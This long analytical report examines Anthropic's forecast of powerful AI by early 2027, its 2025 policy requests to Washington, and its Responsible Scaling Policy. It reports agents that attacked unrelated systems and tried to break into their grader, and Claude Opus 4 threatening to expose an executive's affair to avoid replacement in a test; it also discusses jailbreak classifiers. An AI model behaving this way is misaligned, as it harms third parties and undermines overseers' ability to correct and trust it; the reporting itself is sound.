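In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. Two months later outside evaluators reported that Anthropic's pace had doubled, according to Ben Linford's newsletter article *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (2026). Greenblatt had doubted that a large acceleration would come this early.

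The later milestones look further off. At the end of November Amodei was proposing speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement", which would make little sense if AI were already doing all of Anthropic's research. Progress in 2026 was probably faster than Greenblatt expected but slower than the schedule he drew up for Anthropic. He had said that in this case he would expect AI to advance faster than he had thought, and that Anthropic should probably move its date back. Even if AI had fully matched the schedule in June, usually finishing tasks of several weeks, he would have raised his estimate of the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 only from 6 to about 15 percent.

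### Intelligence: strongest in mathematics

Engineering speed is a convenient proxy for powerful AI, but it is not enough on its own to meet the definition. The core of the definition is intelligence, where AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. Amodei's essays include the ability to prove unsolved theorems among the requirements, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 meets that requirement about as clearly as any single result could.

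The proof also bears on another of his examples, writing difficult codebases from scratch. Claude and Levent Alpöge produced it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The first version ran to 17.4 million lines. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, so the original was about 229 times as long as it had to be. Every line was valid, but no senior engineer would be pleased with such a long program. A Nobel-level mathematician is valued for economy and insight as well as correctness, and the original looks much less impressive on the first two, though it counts in Claude's favour that it also did the cutting.

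Computer science is the next best case. Linford reports that a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day of work. Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in some of the world's most important software during its first tests.

Evidence of this kind is thinner for biology and engineering, the other two fields named in the letter. Amodei wrote in June that four years earlier AI could hardly produce one sensible line of code, that it now wrote most of the code at the big AI companies, and that it had made similar gains in biology and physics. Gains of that size could still leave AI below the level of a Nobel laureate. He also wrote that serious biological risks "may soon follow" those in cybersecurity, which suggests that he thought AI was less advanced in biology.

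A fair reading is that AI in late 2026 matches or beats the best people at proving theorems and in parts of computer science, but has yet to show the same in biology or engineering. That falls short of "most disciplines", even in the letter's milder version. The evidence also comes largely from successes, which companies announce more readily than failures. Those failures matter because the letter's highly capable employee would have to solve ordinary problems reliably, while a laureate can be recognized for solving one famous problem.

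### Autonomy: long runs, sometimes in the wrong direction

Models now work alone for much longer than they did when Anthropic wrote to the White House. By June 2026, Mythos Preview could work for more than 16 hours. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026). Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so Fable's task was to turn a very long argument into steps that a computer would accept, which is closer to a demanding engineering project than to a mathematical discovery.

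In running time, 30 hours is a little over a day. At ten times human speed, it would be 300 hours of human work, or seven and a half working weeks. If the definition means human time, AI of late 2026 has reached its longest period, at least for work that a computer can check as it goes along. Lean flags a false step in a proof immediately, while a mistake about a client's wishes on the first day may not come to light for a week.

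The AI agents in Amodei's account of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face behaved very unlike the letter's highly capable employee. Without being asked to, a swarm of them attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. They also tried to break into the program that was grading their work. Amodei adds that similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

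The agents met part of the definition. They kept working towards a goal, used the internet and coordinated with one another, all of which appear on Amodei's list, but they lacked the restraint of a good employee. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. AI might therefore acquire the dangerous parts of autonomy well before anyone would trust it with a task that takes a week.

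### Interfaces, physical tools and copies

The models of 2026 clearly use many of a remote worker's digital tools, and the letter requires no particular level of skill with them. The models write and merge code, search software for flaws and act on the internet. Finding ten thousand vulnerabilities may well meet the essays' stricter standard for one kind of work, but it doesn't show how the same model would edit a film or handle a difficult negotiation.

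AI's successes in 2026 provide the least evidence about its control of robots and laboratory equipment. Mathematics needs no instruments, and when Amodei listed the fields in which AI had advanced, he named biology, physics, mathematics, finance, law and translation but not robotics. Greenblatt did not test physical work. The letter's standard is low here too, since a model that can operate a laboratory machine through its software meets this part of the definition, even if it wastes half the samples and is no use in a laboratory.

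The number of copies Anthropic can run depends on money as well as technology. Even if a model had the intellect of a Nobel laureate, the company could run relatively few copies if it couldn't afford the chips. Anthropic is still paying for the computing clusters that would run the millions of copies Amodei describes. *Dario Amodei wants 'a country of geniuses in a data center'* (Shao, 2026) reports that, according to the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic financed its computing power with convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and a deal with the chip company Broadcom. Analysts doubted that the company could keep raising investment-grade funding for long.

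### Whether powerful AI has arrived, and when others expect it

Anthropic doesn't appear to have declared its forecast either right or wrong. Amodei came closest in June 2026, when he remarked that another year or two of scaling would probably bring powerful AI, which implies he thought it had not yet arrived. In September he argued that slowing down could provide "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", which again places the decisive level in the future. By the end of November he was writing that AI was "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". This describes a process well under way, but he did not say that the country of geniuses had arrived, and he had a good opportunity to say so there if he thought it had.

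AI of late 2026 partly meets the letter's version of the definition. The case is strong in mathematics and reasonable for long autonomous work. AI is still some way from meeting the essays' stricter version. However, the periods in which the letter and the summary expected powerful AI have not ended, and AI improved so much during 2026 that a few more months could change this assessment for several fields.

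Other published dates are mostly later than early 2027, though they refer to different milestones. *AI 2027* puts a comparable level of AI in September 2027, but it describes one possible scenario, and its dates are not necessarily its writers' central expectations. OpenAI said publicly in autumn 2025 that it was aiming for automated AI research by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, called this an internal goal and said the company might be quite wrong about the date. Clark and Favaro wrote in June 2026 that AI might be able to design and improve its own successors without human help within two years or sooner. Greenblatt was the most cautious of these forecasters in 2025. He thought AI at least as capable as Anthropic's powerful AI was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten, and he considered society badly unprepared for it.

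These dates are closer together than they look. If AI research is automated in 2028, powerful AI could follow within months, because the automated researchers would help build it. Greenblatt thought that plausible, but he also thought it could take one to four years to get from automated engineering to AI that can do almost anything. Much of the disagreement between forecasts of 2027 and 2031 is about how long that final step will take, and nobody has data on that yet.

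Outsiders may also be late to learn whether powerful AI has arrived, because Anthropic forecast only that it would exist, not that the public would be able to use it. The quantum proof came from a model that Anthropic had not released, and the company offers Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 without its safeguards, only to vetted groups. Greenblatt expected strong public evidence to appear fairly soon after such a system was built. Until then, Anthropic would be best placed to judge whether its own forecast had come true.

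## What Anthropic asked the US government for in 2025

In its March 2025 letter, Anthropic made about thirty recommendations in six groups. It asked for government testing of AI models, tighter controls on chip exports, better security at AI laboratories, 50 gigawatts of new power, wider use of AI in federal offices and better economic data. The company presented them as preparation for a "country of geniuses" that might arrive within two years. But many of the requests are fairly ordinary, and a government that expected AI to improve slowly could have granted them too.

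Two hypothetical scenarios help show how much each request depends on Anthropic's forecast. In the first, AI stops improving in March 2025, at about the level of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the month before. A request that would serve no purpose in this scenario depends on the level of AI that Anthropic expected. In the second, AI keeps improving but does not reach the "powerful AI" benchmark until 2035. A request that would serve no purpose in this scenario depends on when Anthropic expected powerful AI to arrive.

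| Request | If AI had stalled in March 2025 | If powerful AI comes in 2035 | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Less to test for | Still makes sense | Particular dangerous abilities |
| Export controls | Much harder to justify | Sales of today's chips matter less, chipmaking equipment more | Level and date |
| Laboratory security | Worth doing, to a lower standard | Still makes sense | Level, in part |
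| 50 gigawatts by 2027 | Largely unnecessary | Needed only if training keeps growing as fast | Size and timing of training runs |
| AI in federal offices | Still makes sense | Still makes sense | Neither |
| Economic data | Less urgent | Works better, with more years of data | Level |

### Testing models for dangerous abilities

Anthropic wanted the government to be able to quickly assess any powerful model, American or foreign, for its national security uses and misuses. It asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department office that had signed testing agreements with Anthropic and other AI companies. It also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, to design security tests with the intelligence agencies and AI developers. The testing would require computers cleared for classified work and a team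 that understood both AI and national security.

Anthropic's evidence was mostly about biology. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become worryingly better at supporting parts of biological weapons development. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, answered most of Anthropic's questions about making such weapons, even when the questions were openly malicious. Anthropic didn't think R1 was capable enough to be dangerous yet, but a model could be dangerous in this way without being powerful AI. Anthropic also gave a looser timetable for these risks than for powerful AI. It expected dramatic advances over the next two to four years, that is, up to 2029, particularly in biological weapons and cybersecurity.

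The request would therefore make just as much sense if powerful AI came in 2035. A later date might even help, since the government would have more time to learn how to test.

Anthropic wrote that developers like itself should have to test their systems "if there is evidence that AI systems pose critical national security risks", but that the government first needed the means to produce and weigh that evidence. This is an if-then commitment for a government. Its condition doesn't mention powerful AI, so a mediocre model that was good with pathogens would meet it, while harmless powerful AI would not.

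Anthropic left open how much evidence would be enough to justify compulsory testing and who would decide. The condition is also somewhat circular, because the best evidence comes from testing, and a developer that refuses voluntary tests helps keep the case for compulsory ones weak. By June 2026 the company had stopped waiting and asked Congress to require AI companies to have their most powerful models independently tested for safety, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). That same month, Amodei still estimated that powerful AI was a year or two away.

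### Chips and the length of the race

Anthropic's requests on chips were more specific and depended more on the forecast. It asked the administration to extend export controls to the H20, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2024 for sale to China that American export rules did not cover. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 at the initial training of a model but very good at generating text. Developers now improve their models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the good attempts, which requires generating a lot of text.

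To make chip smuggling harder, Anthropic also asked for a lower limit on the orders that buyers could place without review. Under the Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, buyers in a middle tier of countries could order just under 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, this way. These orders didn't count towards the rule's caps, and thirty of them would total almost 51,000 chips. Anthropic left the exact limit to the officials who review chip buyers.

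Anthropic wanted a stricter rule for countries with a high risk of smuggling, which would have to sign an agreement with the US government before hosting a data center with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. Each country would agree to align its export controls with America's, act against smuggling to China and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. Anthropic also asked for more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls.

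The controls deprive American firms of a large market and strain relations with friendly countries. These harms are easier to defend if the chips are expected to soon run a "country of geniuses" rather than just better office software.

In *Questions for the Record*, written answers to a House committee that September, Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark (2025), argued that large sales of the H20 would speed up Chinese AI "during the 2026-2027 window when we expect very powerful AI systems to emerge". ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered $16 billion worth of the chips in the first quarter of 2025 alone, and those chips would still be running if powerful AI arrived in two years.

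By 2035 the H20 will be eleven years old, and hardly anyone will want to train a leading model on it. China will also have had ten years to learn to make its own chips. In a comparison of the replies to OSTP, Just Security reported that the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, thought in 2025 that American controls hurt American firms without slowing China much. That objection is stronger if the race is longer, because the controls give Chinese firms a reason to replace American suppliers and they would have more time to do it.

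Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that China had been investing in chips for more than a decade and still depended on foreign designs and factories. The best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and their makers probably produced a hundred times as many. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) especially emphasizes the machines that make chips. China can stockpile or smuggle finished chips, but a full set of manufacturing equipment is very hard to copy and lets its owner produce chips for years.

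A government would want controls on chipmaking tools for a race lasting until 2035. Anthropic's March letter mentions these tools only in general terms. Its detailed proposals are all about finished chips, smuggling and enforcement, an emphasis that fits a short race.

### Security at AI laboratories

Export controls achieve much less if someone can steal a trained model, because a thief who copies the weights gets the product of all the computing power used in training without buying any chips. Anthropic therefore called on the government to help protect the leading AI companies.

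Anthropic asked for classified and unclassified channels through which AI laboratories and intelligence agencies could warn each other of threats. It also asked for faster security clearances for company staff, new NIST standards for the buildings and computers used to train models, and standards for confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip processes it. It wanted the intelligence agencies to treat foreign AI development as a top priority.

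Most of this would be worth doing with the models of early 2025. Anthropic pointed out that investors already valued individual AI systems in the high billions of dollars. In one request, Anthropic looked further ahead and asked for a government study of the security that "highly agentic" models, which act on their own, might need. The danger from these models includes what they might do themselves, and the security they need depends on how capable and independent they become.

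If powerful AI arrived in 2035, these measures would be somewhat less urgent, but most of the reasons for them would remain. New standards take years to write and put into practice, and Anthropic set no deadline for any of the measures.

### Fifty gigawatts

Anthropic's request with the clearest deadline was a national target of 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027. It also asked for faster permits, quicker approval of power lines and the use of federal land. Anthropic based the target on its projection that training a single leading model would take about 5 gigawatts by 2027, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. It expected several companies to need that much, and customers' use of the finished models to require more.

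Four months later the company revised these figures. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) projects that training one model will require 2 gigawatts in 2027 and 5 gigawatts only in 2028. It also moves the 50-gigawatt target to 2028 and counts it as the total capacity American AI would need, not as additional power. That makes the target smaller, though Anthropic calls it a minimum.

Anthropic based the total on a simple estimate that a handful of American companies, each training a model in a 5-gigawatt data center, would need 20 to 25 gigawatts. Many experts expected serving customers to take at least as much again, bringing the total to 40 to 50 gigawatts. Anthropic checked this against outside forecasts, one of which put demand from American AI chips and related equipment at 56 gigawatts in 2028, before counting cooling.

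The energy request depends on companies continuing to build larger data centers, not on powerful AI arriving on time. Companies might build them for years without producing powerful AI, or stop when one more doubling in size would have produced it. If powerful AI were delayed until 2035 because it needed more computing power, the energy request could remain almost unchanged. The case for the request would be weaker if the delay came from investors losing patience.

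The original 2027 deadline was hardly practical in any case. Anthropic estimated in July that a data center of this kind could take up to two years to build, so a site opening by 2028 would need its permits by 2026. By that estimate, meeting the 2027 deadline required permits in 2025, the year the company first proposed it. Connecting a new power plant to the grid typically takes another four to six years of utility approvals, some of which can overlap with the rest of the process. The United States added roughly 40 gigawatts of generating capacity for all purposes in 2024.

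Anthropic also warned that American developers might have to move their work overseas if they couldn't get enough electricity at home, and that authoritarian states were trying to attract them with cheap energy. The concern about where model weights end up is serious, but Anthropic is one of those developers, so its warning is partly a forecast of decisions that it and its competitors would make.

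### Federal offices and economic surveys

Anthropic asked the administration to find every case where federal employees process text, images, audio or video and to add suitable AI systems. It suggested starting with large programs such as tax processing, veterans' health care and Social Security, which have well-known backlogs. It also wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to buy AI faster, and proposed a joint working group to recommend changes to federal purchasing rules.

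This request does not depend on a forecast. If the AI of early 2025 could shorten the wait for a disability benefit, the government should have considered using it, however AI developed afterward. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, raised a concern about whether current tools work, warning in its own reply to OSTP that hasty agencies might waste public money on "snake oil".

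The pace of improvement affects how the government should buy AI. Clark told Congress that agencies had to seek new security approval for each version of a model, which left them months behind. He proposed approving families of models at once. This would help if models change every few months, whether or not any reaches the level of a Nobel laureate.

Anthropic's economic requests were modest for a company that expected AI to "fundamentally transform our economy". It wanted the Census Bureau to add questions about AI use to its survey of how Americans spend their time, and to ask businesses which tasks they give to AI. Researchers could then match the answers to O*NET, the Labor Department's catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. Anthropic also wanted officials to track whether spending on computing power raises growth, and to study what AI might do to the tax base. For example,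 a government that relies on taxing wages could run short of money if AI took over much of people's paid work.

These questions matter because Anthropic expected AI capable enough to require rethinking the tax base, but they are poorly suited to the date it expected. If the Census Bureau had added questions to its annual business survey in 2026, it would have had at most one or two rounds of answers before early 2027, and officials would have had no time to act on them. The same surveys would be much more useful if powerful AI came in 2035, because officials would have nearly a decade of figures showing which jobs were changing first. Someone who firmly expected powerful AI within two years would probably have asked for emergency plans as well as better surveys.

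### Where the date went in later documents

Anthropic kept using its benchmark in 2025, mainly when it talked to Congress about China. In June, Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". He shortened the definition to a major advance on current systems and the image of a country of geniuses, leaving out the list of properties. He also repeated the requests for chip controls, government testing, federal adoption and 50 gigawatts by 2027.

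Clark's detailed evidence, however, was about particular abilities rather than comparisons with laureates. Some public tests suggested that an updated version of R1 was close to the best American models, but Anthropic's private tests put it about six months behind in most areas. When Anthropic asked models to speed up the training of another AI, the updated R1 achieved a median improvement of 8.5 percent, compared with 200 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 400 percent for an experienced engineer. On a set of tasks about designing and acquiring dangerous pathogens, it scored about 22 out of 100, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. Clark used these results to make a good argument that the government needed its own tests, which developers couldn't see in advance and prepare for.

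Clark also gave a reason for testing that the March letter hadn't included. In an extreme experiment, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails, which implied that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark wanted the government to test models for this kind of behaviour as well as for whether they could help with weapons.

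By December Chhabra had dropped the late 2026 date and kept only the broader claim that powerful AI would arrive "during this Administration". He said relaxing the chip controls would be a historic mistake only if AI progress continued on its current trajectory. That is more careful than Clark's answer in September, and it doesn't tie the case for controls to a particular year.

Two documents from July 2025 don't use the date in their arguments. *Build AI in America* bases its case on computing power, as described above. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes a law that would require the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a summary of how they tested each new model. The law would make it illegal for a developer to lie about following its framework, so existing whistleblower protections would also apply.

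Anthropic proposed using measures such as computing power, test performance, revenue and spending to determine which companies had to comply. It suggested cutoffs such as $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. In June 2026, it released a framework (Anthropic, 2026) that raised the revenue cutoff to $500 million, added a minimum amount of training computation and allowed for a capability threshold later. Regulators can verify a company's revenue more easily than whether a model equals a Nobel laureate in most disciplines, a judgment that could be disputed in court for years.

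A transparency law also has to be in place before a dangerous model is built, and Anthropic's proposal would be equally useful whether that happened in 2027 or 2035. California passed such a law, SB 53, in 2025. Anthropic supported it partly because it would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices when competition increased. The company kept asking for a federal version.

### The AI Action Plan

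The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released in July, granted much of what Anthropic had asked for. The administration had renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it kept the office and gave it a role in evaluating advanced models for national security risks. The plan promises faster permits for data centers and power plants, a better grid and wider use of AI across government. It also directs the intelligence agencies to collect and share information about foreign AI projects.

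On jobs, the plan calls for the statistical agencies to study AI's effects with data they already collect, whereas Anthropic wanted new survey questions. It also creates a research hub in the Labor Department to plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels". Planning for a range is a sensible way to prepare for powerful AI without first agreeing on when it will arrive. Officials can plan separately for AI displacing 2 percent of office workers and for it displacing 20 percent, then watch which case the employment data begin to resemble.

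The White House justified these steps differently. In its introduction, it describes a race for global dominance and promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", but it does not specify what level AI will reach or in what year. It also assures workers that AI will complement their work rather than replace it, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's forecast of millions of tireless AI systems with the intellect of Nobel laureates. The administration was willing to accept much of Anthropic's list without adopting its forecast, which is fairly strong evidence that those requests could be justified without the forecast.

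The overlap between the plan and Anthropic's submission is weak evidence of the company's influence, because the White House could have written most of these passages without reading the submission. In its response to the plan, Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations "reflect" what it had submitted. But OpenAI (2025), which presented its proposals under the banner of "freedom of intelligence", also asked for energy and infrastructure reforms, as did Google and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives. Most of the replies that Just Security compared also complained about slow adoption in government.

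Anthropic disagreed with the administration mainly about chips and transparency. The plan calls for denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries, yet the administration had just reversed its position and decided to allow H20 sales to China. Anthropic accepted that Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20, but said that Huawei couldn't make enough of them and that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can fetch data while generating text). It also rejected the hope that buying American chips would distract China from building its own.

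Anthropic wanted the White House's AI Action Plan to do more on transparency. The plan also creates no new testing requirement for developers, though according to Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, it suggests that regulators might eventually use evaluations when they apply existing laws to AI. The White House wanted fewer rules and proposed withholding some federal money from states with burdensome AI laws. Anthropic opposed any ban on state AI laws unless the federal government set its own standard.

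The company was also vaguer about the date in this response. It wrote that powerful AI systems would be developed "in the coming years", whereas four months earlier it had forecast late 2026 or early 2027.

### The charge of self-interest

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and one of the three officials who signed the Action Plan, made the best-known accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. After Clark described AI in a post as a "real and mysterious creature", Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was still making the accusation in August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). By then, the investor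 Gavin Baker was also repeating a second-hand story that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world.

Clark called the attack perplexing and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei answered the charge about startups in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that damaging them "makes no sense for us". He added that the company had supported exempting smaller firms from California's SB 53. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports his view that managing AI's effects on society should be a matter of policy over politics.

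Anthropic would benefit commercially from several of its requests to the government. More power and faster permits would help it build data centers, and chip controls would hold back DeepSeek and other Chinese competitors. Federal adoption of AI would bring it customers. In his testimony, Clark described Claude Gov, the company's models for national security work, before proposing an AI assistant for every government employee. Compulsory testing would add relatively little burden. Jones (2025) noted in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* that Anthropic had already volunteered a model for government tests in America and Britain.

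The details of Anthropic's proposals support Amodei's answer about startups. A company trying to burden small rivals with paperwork would be unlikely to exempt developers with less than $100 million in revenue and then propose raising the cutoff to $500 million. Google and OpenAI wanted federal law to override state AI laws, but Anthropic did not ask for this in its March letter, although it would have benefited too. Anthropic also disagreed over export controls with Microsoft and with Nvidia, whose chips the whole industry depends on.

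In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world with majority owners based in China. Chhabra offered this as another example of restraint, telling the Senate that it put national security ahead of near-term profit. The company probably did lose sales. But he also complained that Chinese laboratories were training their own models to imitate American ones, so the ban also protects Anthropic's technology. Because the ban serves both Anthropic's interests and its stated principles, outsiders can't tell from the policy alone how much each motivated it.

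The forecast helps Anthropic most by adding urgency to its requests. Officials might have approved data centers and bought AI assistants anyway, but the prospect of a "country of geniuses" in two years gives them a reason to do it now and worry less about the cost. In *Build AI in America*, Anthropic noted that manufacturers of transformers and circuit breakers hesitated to expand because AI's demand for power might fade. It proposed that the government guarantee their loans, which would leave taxpayers with some of the losses if the forecast was wrong and the demand never came.

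## AI Safety Levels: safeguards tied to specific dangerous abilities

The RSP consists of if-then commitments, so it doesn't depend on a forecast like the one in Anthropic's letters to Washington. When the company can no longer show that a model is well short of a dangerous ability, it has to apply stronger protections to that model.

The idea came from the evaluator METR, whose *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argues that a catastrophe would be much less likely if most developers adopted good policies of this kind. Both that paper and the Carnegie Endowment's primer say voluntary commitments are unlikely to be enough.

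### Version 1.0: classes of models and a promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use to decide how carefully to handle a pathogen. A chess program was ASL-1, because it obviously couldn't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Claude 2, its model at the time, was ASL-2. It could sometimes give information about catastrophic misuse that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to be of much use. A model would be ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could replicate itself.

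Strictly speaking, each ASL number referred to a set of safety measures, but Anthropic also used it for the models that needed them. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, but promised to do so before training an ASL-3 model. Unlike the highest biosafety levels, which cover germs that already exist, the higher ASLs were for systems nobody had built, and Anthropic compared defining them to building an airplane while flying it. Its early guess was that an ASL-4 system would outdo the best humans in some areas of concern but not in all of them. This comes close to describing a general level of AI, and powerful AI would presumably have belonged somewhere above it. But Anthropic warned that the final definition would probably be very different.

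Version 1.0 was unusually precise about how to avoid overshooting a threshold. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, and at least every three months. Anthropic aimed to trigger a warning when a model had one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Suppose the warning triggers at 1 unit and the danger begins at 6. A model at 0.9 units passes. By the next test it has reached 3.6 units, which triggers the warning but is still well short of 6.

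If the tests gave a warning before the ASL-3 measures were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could resume if the tests proved too cautious. Otherwise it would wait until it had the necessary security, and if the model already had the dangerous abilities, executives would decide whether to delete the weights. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, calls the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

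Version 1.0 also rejected the argument, which became important later, that other companies' dangerous models would make it acceptable for Anthropic's own to be dangerous. Anthropic could imagine loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe, but only after consulting governments.

### Versions 2.0 and 2.1: sets of safeguards

Since October 2024, an AI Safety Level (ASL) has been a set of safeguards rather than a class of models. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) divides each set into a deployment standard to prevent misuse and a security standard to prevent theft. A capability threshold is an ability that requires a higher standard. The company can therefore match the protection to the danger. A model that can do a junior researcher's job is well worth stealing, so it needs better security, but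 it doesn't necessarily need a filter that blocks questions about viruses.

Anthropic stopped treating self-replication as a trigger because it decided that the abilities it first had in mind wouldn't require ASL-3 protection. It kept a checkpoint instead, and would test a model more thoroughly once the model could handle a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

Anthropic also relaxed some of its testing rules, including two it had just failed to meet in full. It disclosed that its latest tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline, and that in one domain it hadn't designed them to establish the sixfold buffer. Version 2.0 allows six months between rounds of testing and sets no fixed buffer. The company's reasons are plausible, since rushing makes tests worse and nobody could measure the buffer reliably.

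Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 31 March 2025, less than four weeks after the letter to OSTP, and contains four thresholds. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Threshold | Ability | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security standards |
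| CBRN-4 | Substantially helps the weapons program of a state with moderate resources | Probably ASL-4 standards, which Anthropic had yet to write |
| AI R&D-4 | Can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | ASL-3 security standard, and a written case that the company has made the risks from misaligned goals acceptable |
| AI R&D-5 | Can cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | At least the ASL-4 security standard, and probably a written case as well |

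For CBRN-3, Anthropic compares what attackers could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. It assumes that they have money and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge. A model would reach CBRN-4, the new weapons threshold, if it enabled a team with the skills of new PhD biologists to come close to the abilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

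Version 2.0 had put the two research abilities into a single threshold, although they are very different. An AI could replace a new recruit at Anthropic and still be far from a Nobel laureate. AI R&D-5 is about the speed of the whole field, and Anthropic gave it a number. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024, computing power for training leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were worth another factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training were worth a factor of 3:

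4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Two years of progress at that rate would be 35 × 35, or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. A model would reach AI R&D-5 if the company saw or projected that much progress within one year. The factor of 3 is an informal estimate. If the true figure were 2, two years of progress would be a factor of about 550, and the threshold would be much lower.

In version 2.1 Anthropic also withdrew its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be able to automate a researcher's work before it could help a novice make a weapon, or vice versa, so a single sequence of levels would be misleading. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

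### From a test result to a safeguard

Under version 2.1, a new model went through these steps:

1. Anthropic checked whether the model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. Either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements was enough.
2. If so, testers worked out how attackers might use the model and tried to get dangerous help from a version without safety training, since a thief could remove that training. They also forecast how much the results might improve before the next round.
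3. The company wrote a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the report showed that the model was far enough below every threshold. If it didn't, they had to treat the model as though it had crossed one.
4. The company put the required safeguards in place and tested them, for instance by hiring experts to attack them. The same two people decided whether the results were good enough.
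5. Testers checked that the model didn't need the next standard up.
6. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that were equally strong. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It also had to pause training on any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

The third step puts the burden of proof on the company, so an unclear result counts against the model. Anthropic may sometimes add safeguards that it doesn't need, which is sensible when the alternative is releasing a model that can help with a biological weapon. The weak point is that the chief executive, who had to approve the reports, is also responsible for the company's sales. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust saw the reports before a release but didn't have to approve them.

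### Claude Opus 4 and the first use of ASL-3

Anthropic first used the ASL-3 standards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, because of concern about the CBRN-3 threshold, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some tasks related to such weapons, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before.

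Anthropic was not certain that Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but it applied the ASL-3 standards as a precaution because it "could not rule out the need" for them. It kept the option of removing them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. It concluded that the model didn't need ASL-4. Anthropic released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2, because its gains on the relevant tests were more modest.

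The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, AI models that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block harmful material. They initially covered only biological weapons. Making such a weapon takes many steps over a long time, so Anthropic concentrated on "universal jailbreaks", tricks that reliably get past a model's safeguards. A single answer matters much less, and Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the measures don't aim to stop someone from learning the chemical formula for sarin. The company offered rewards for reports of universal jailbreaks and let some vetted customers work without certain filters.

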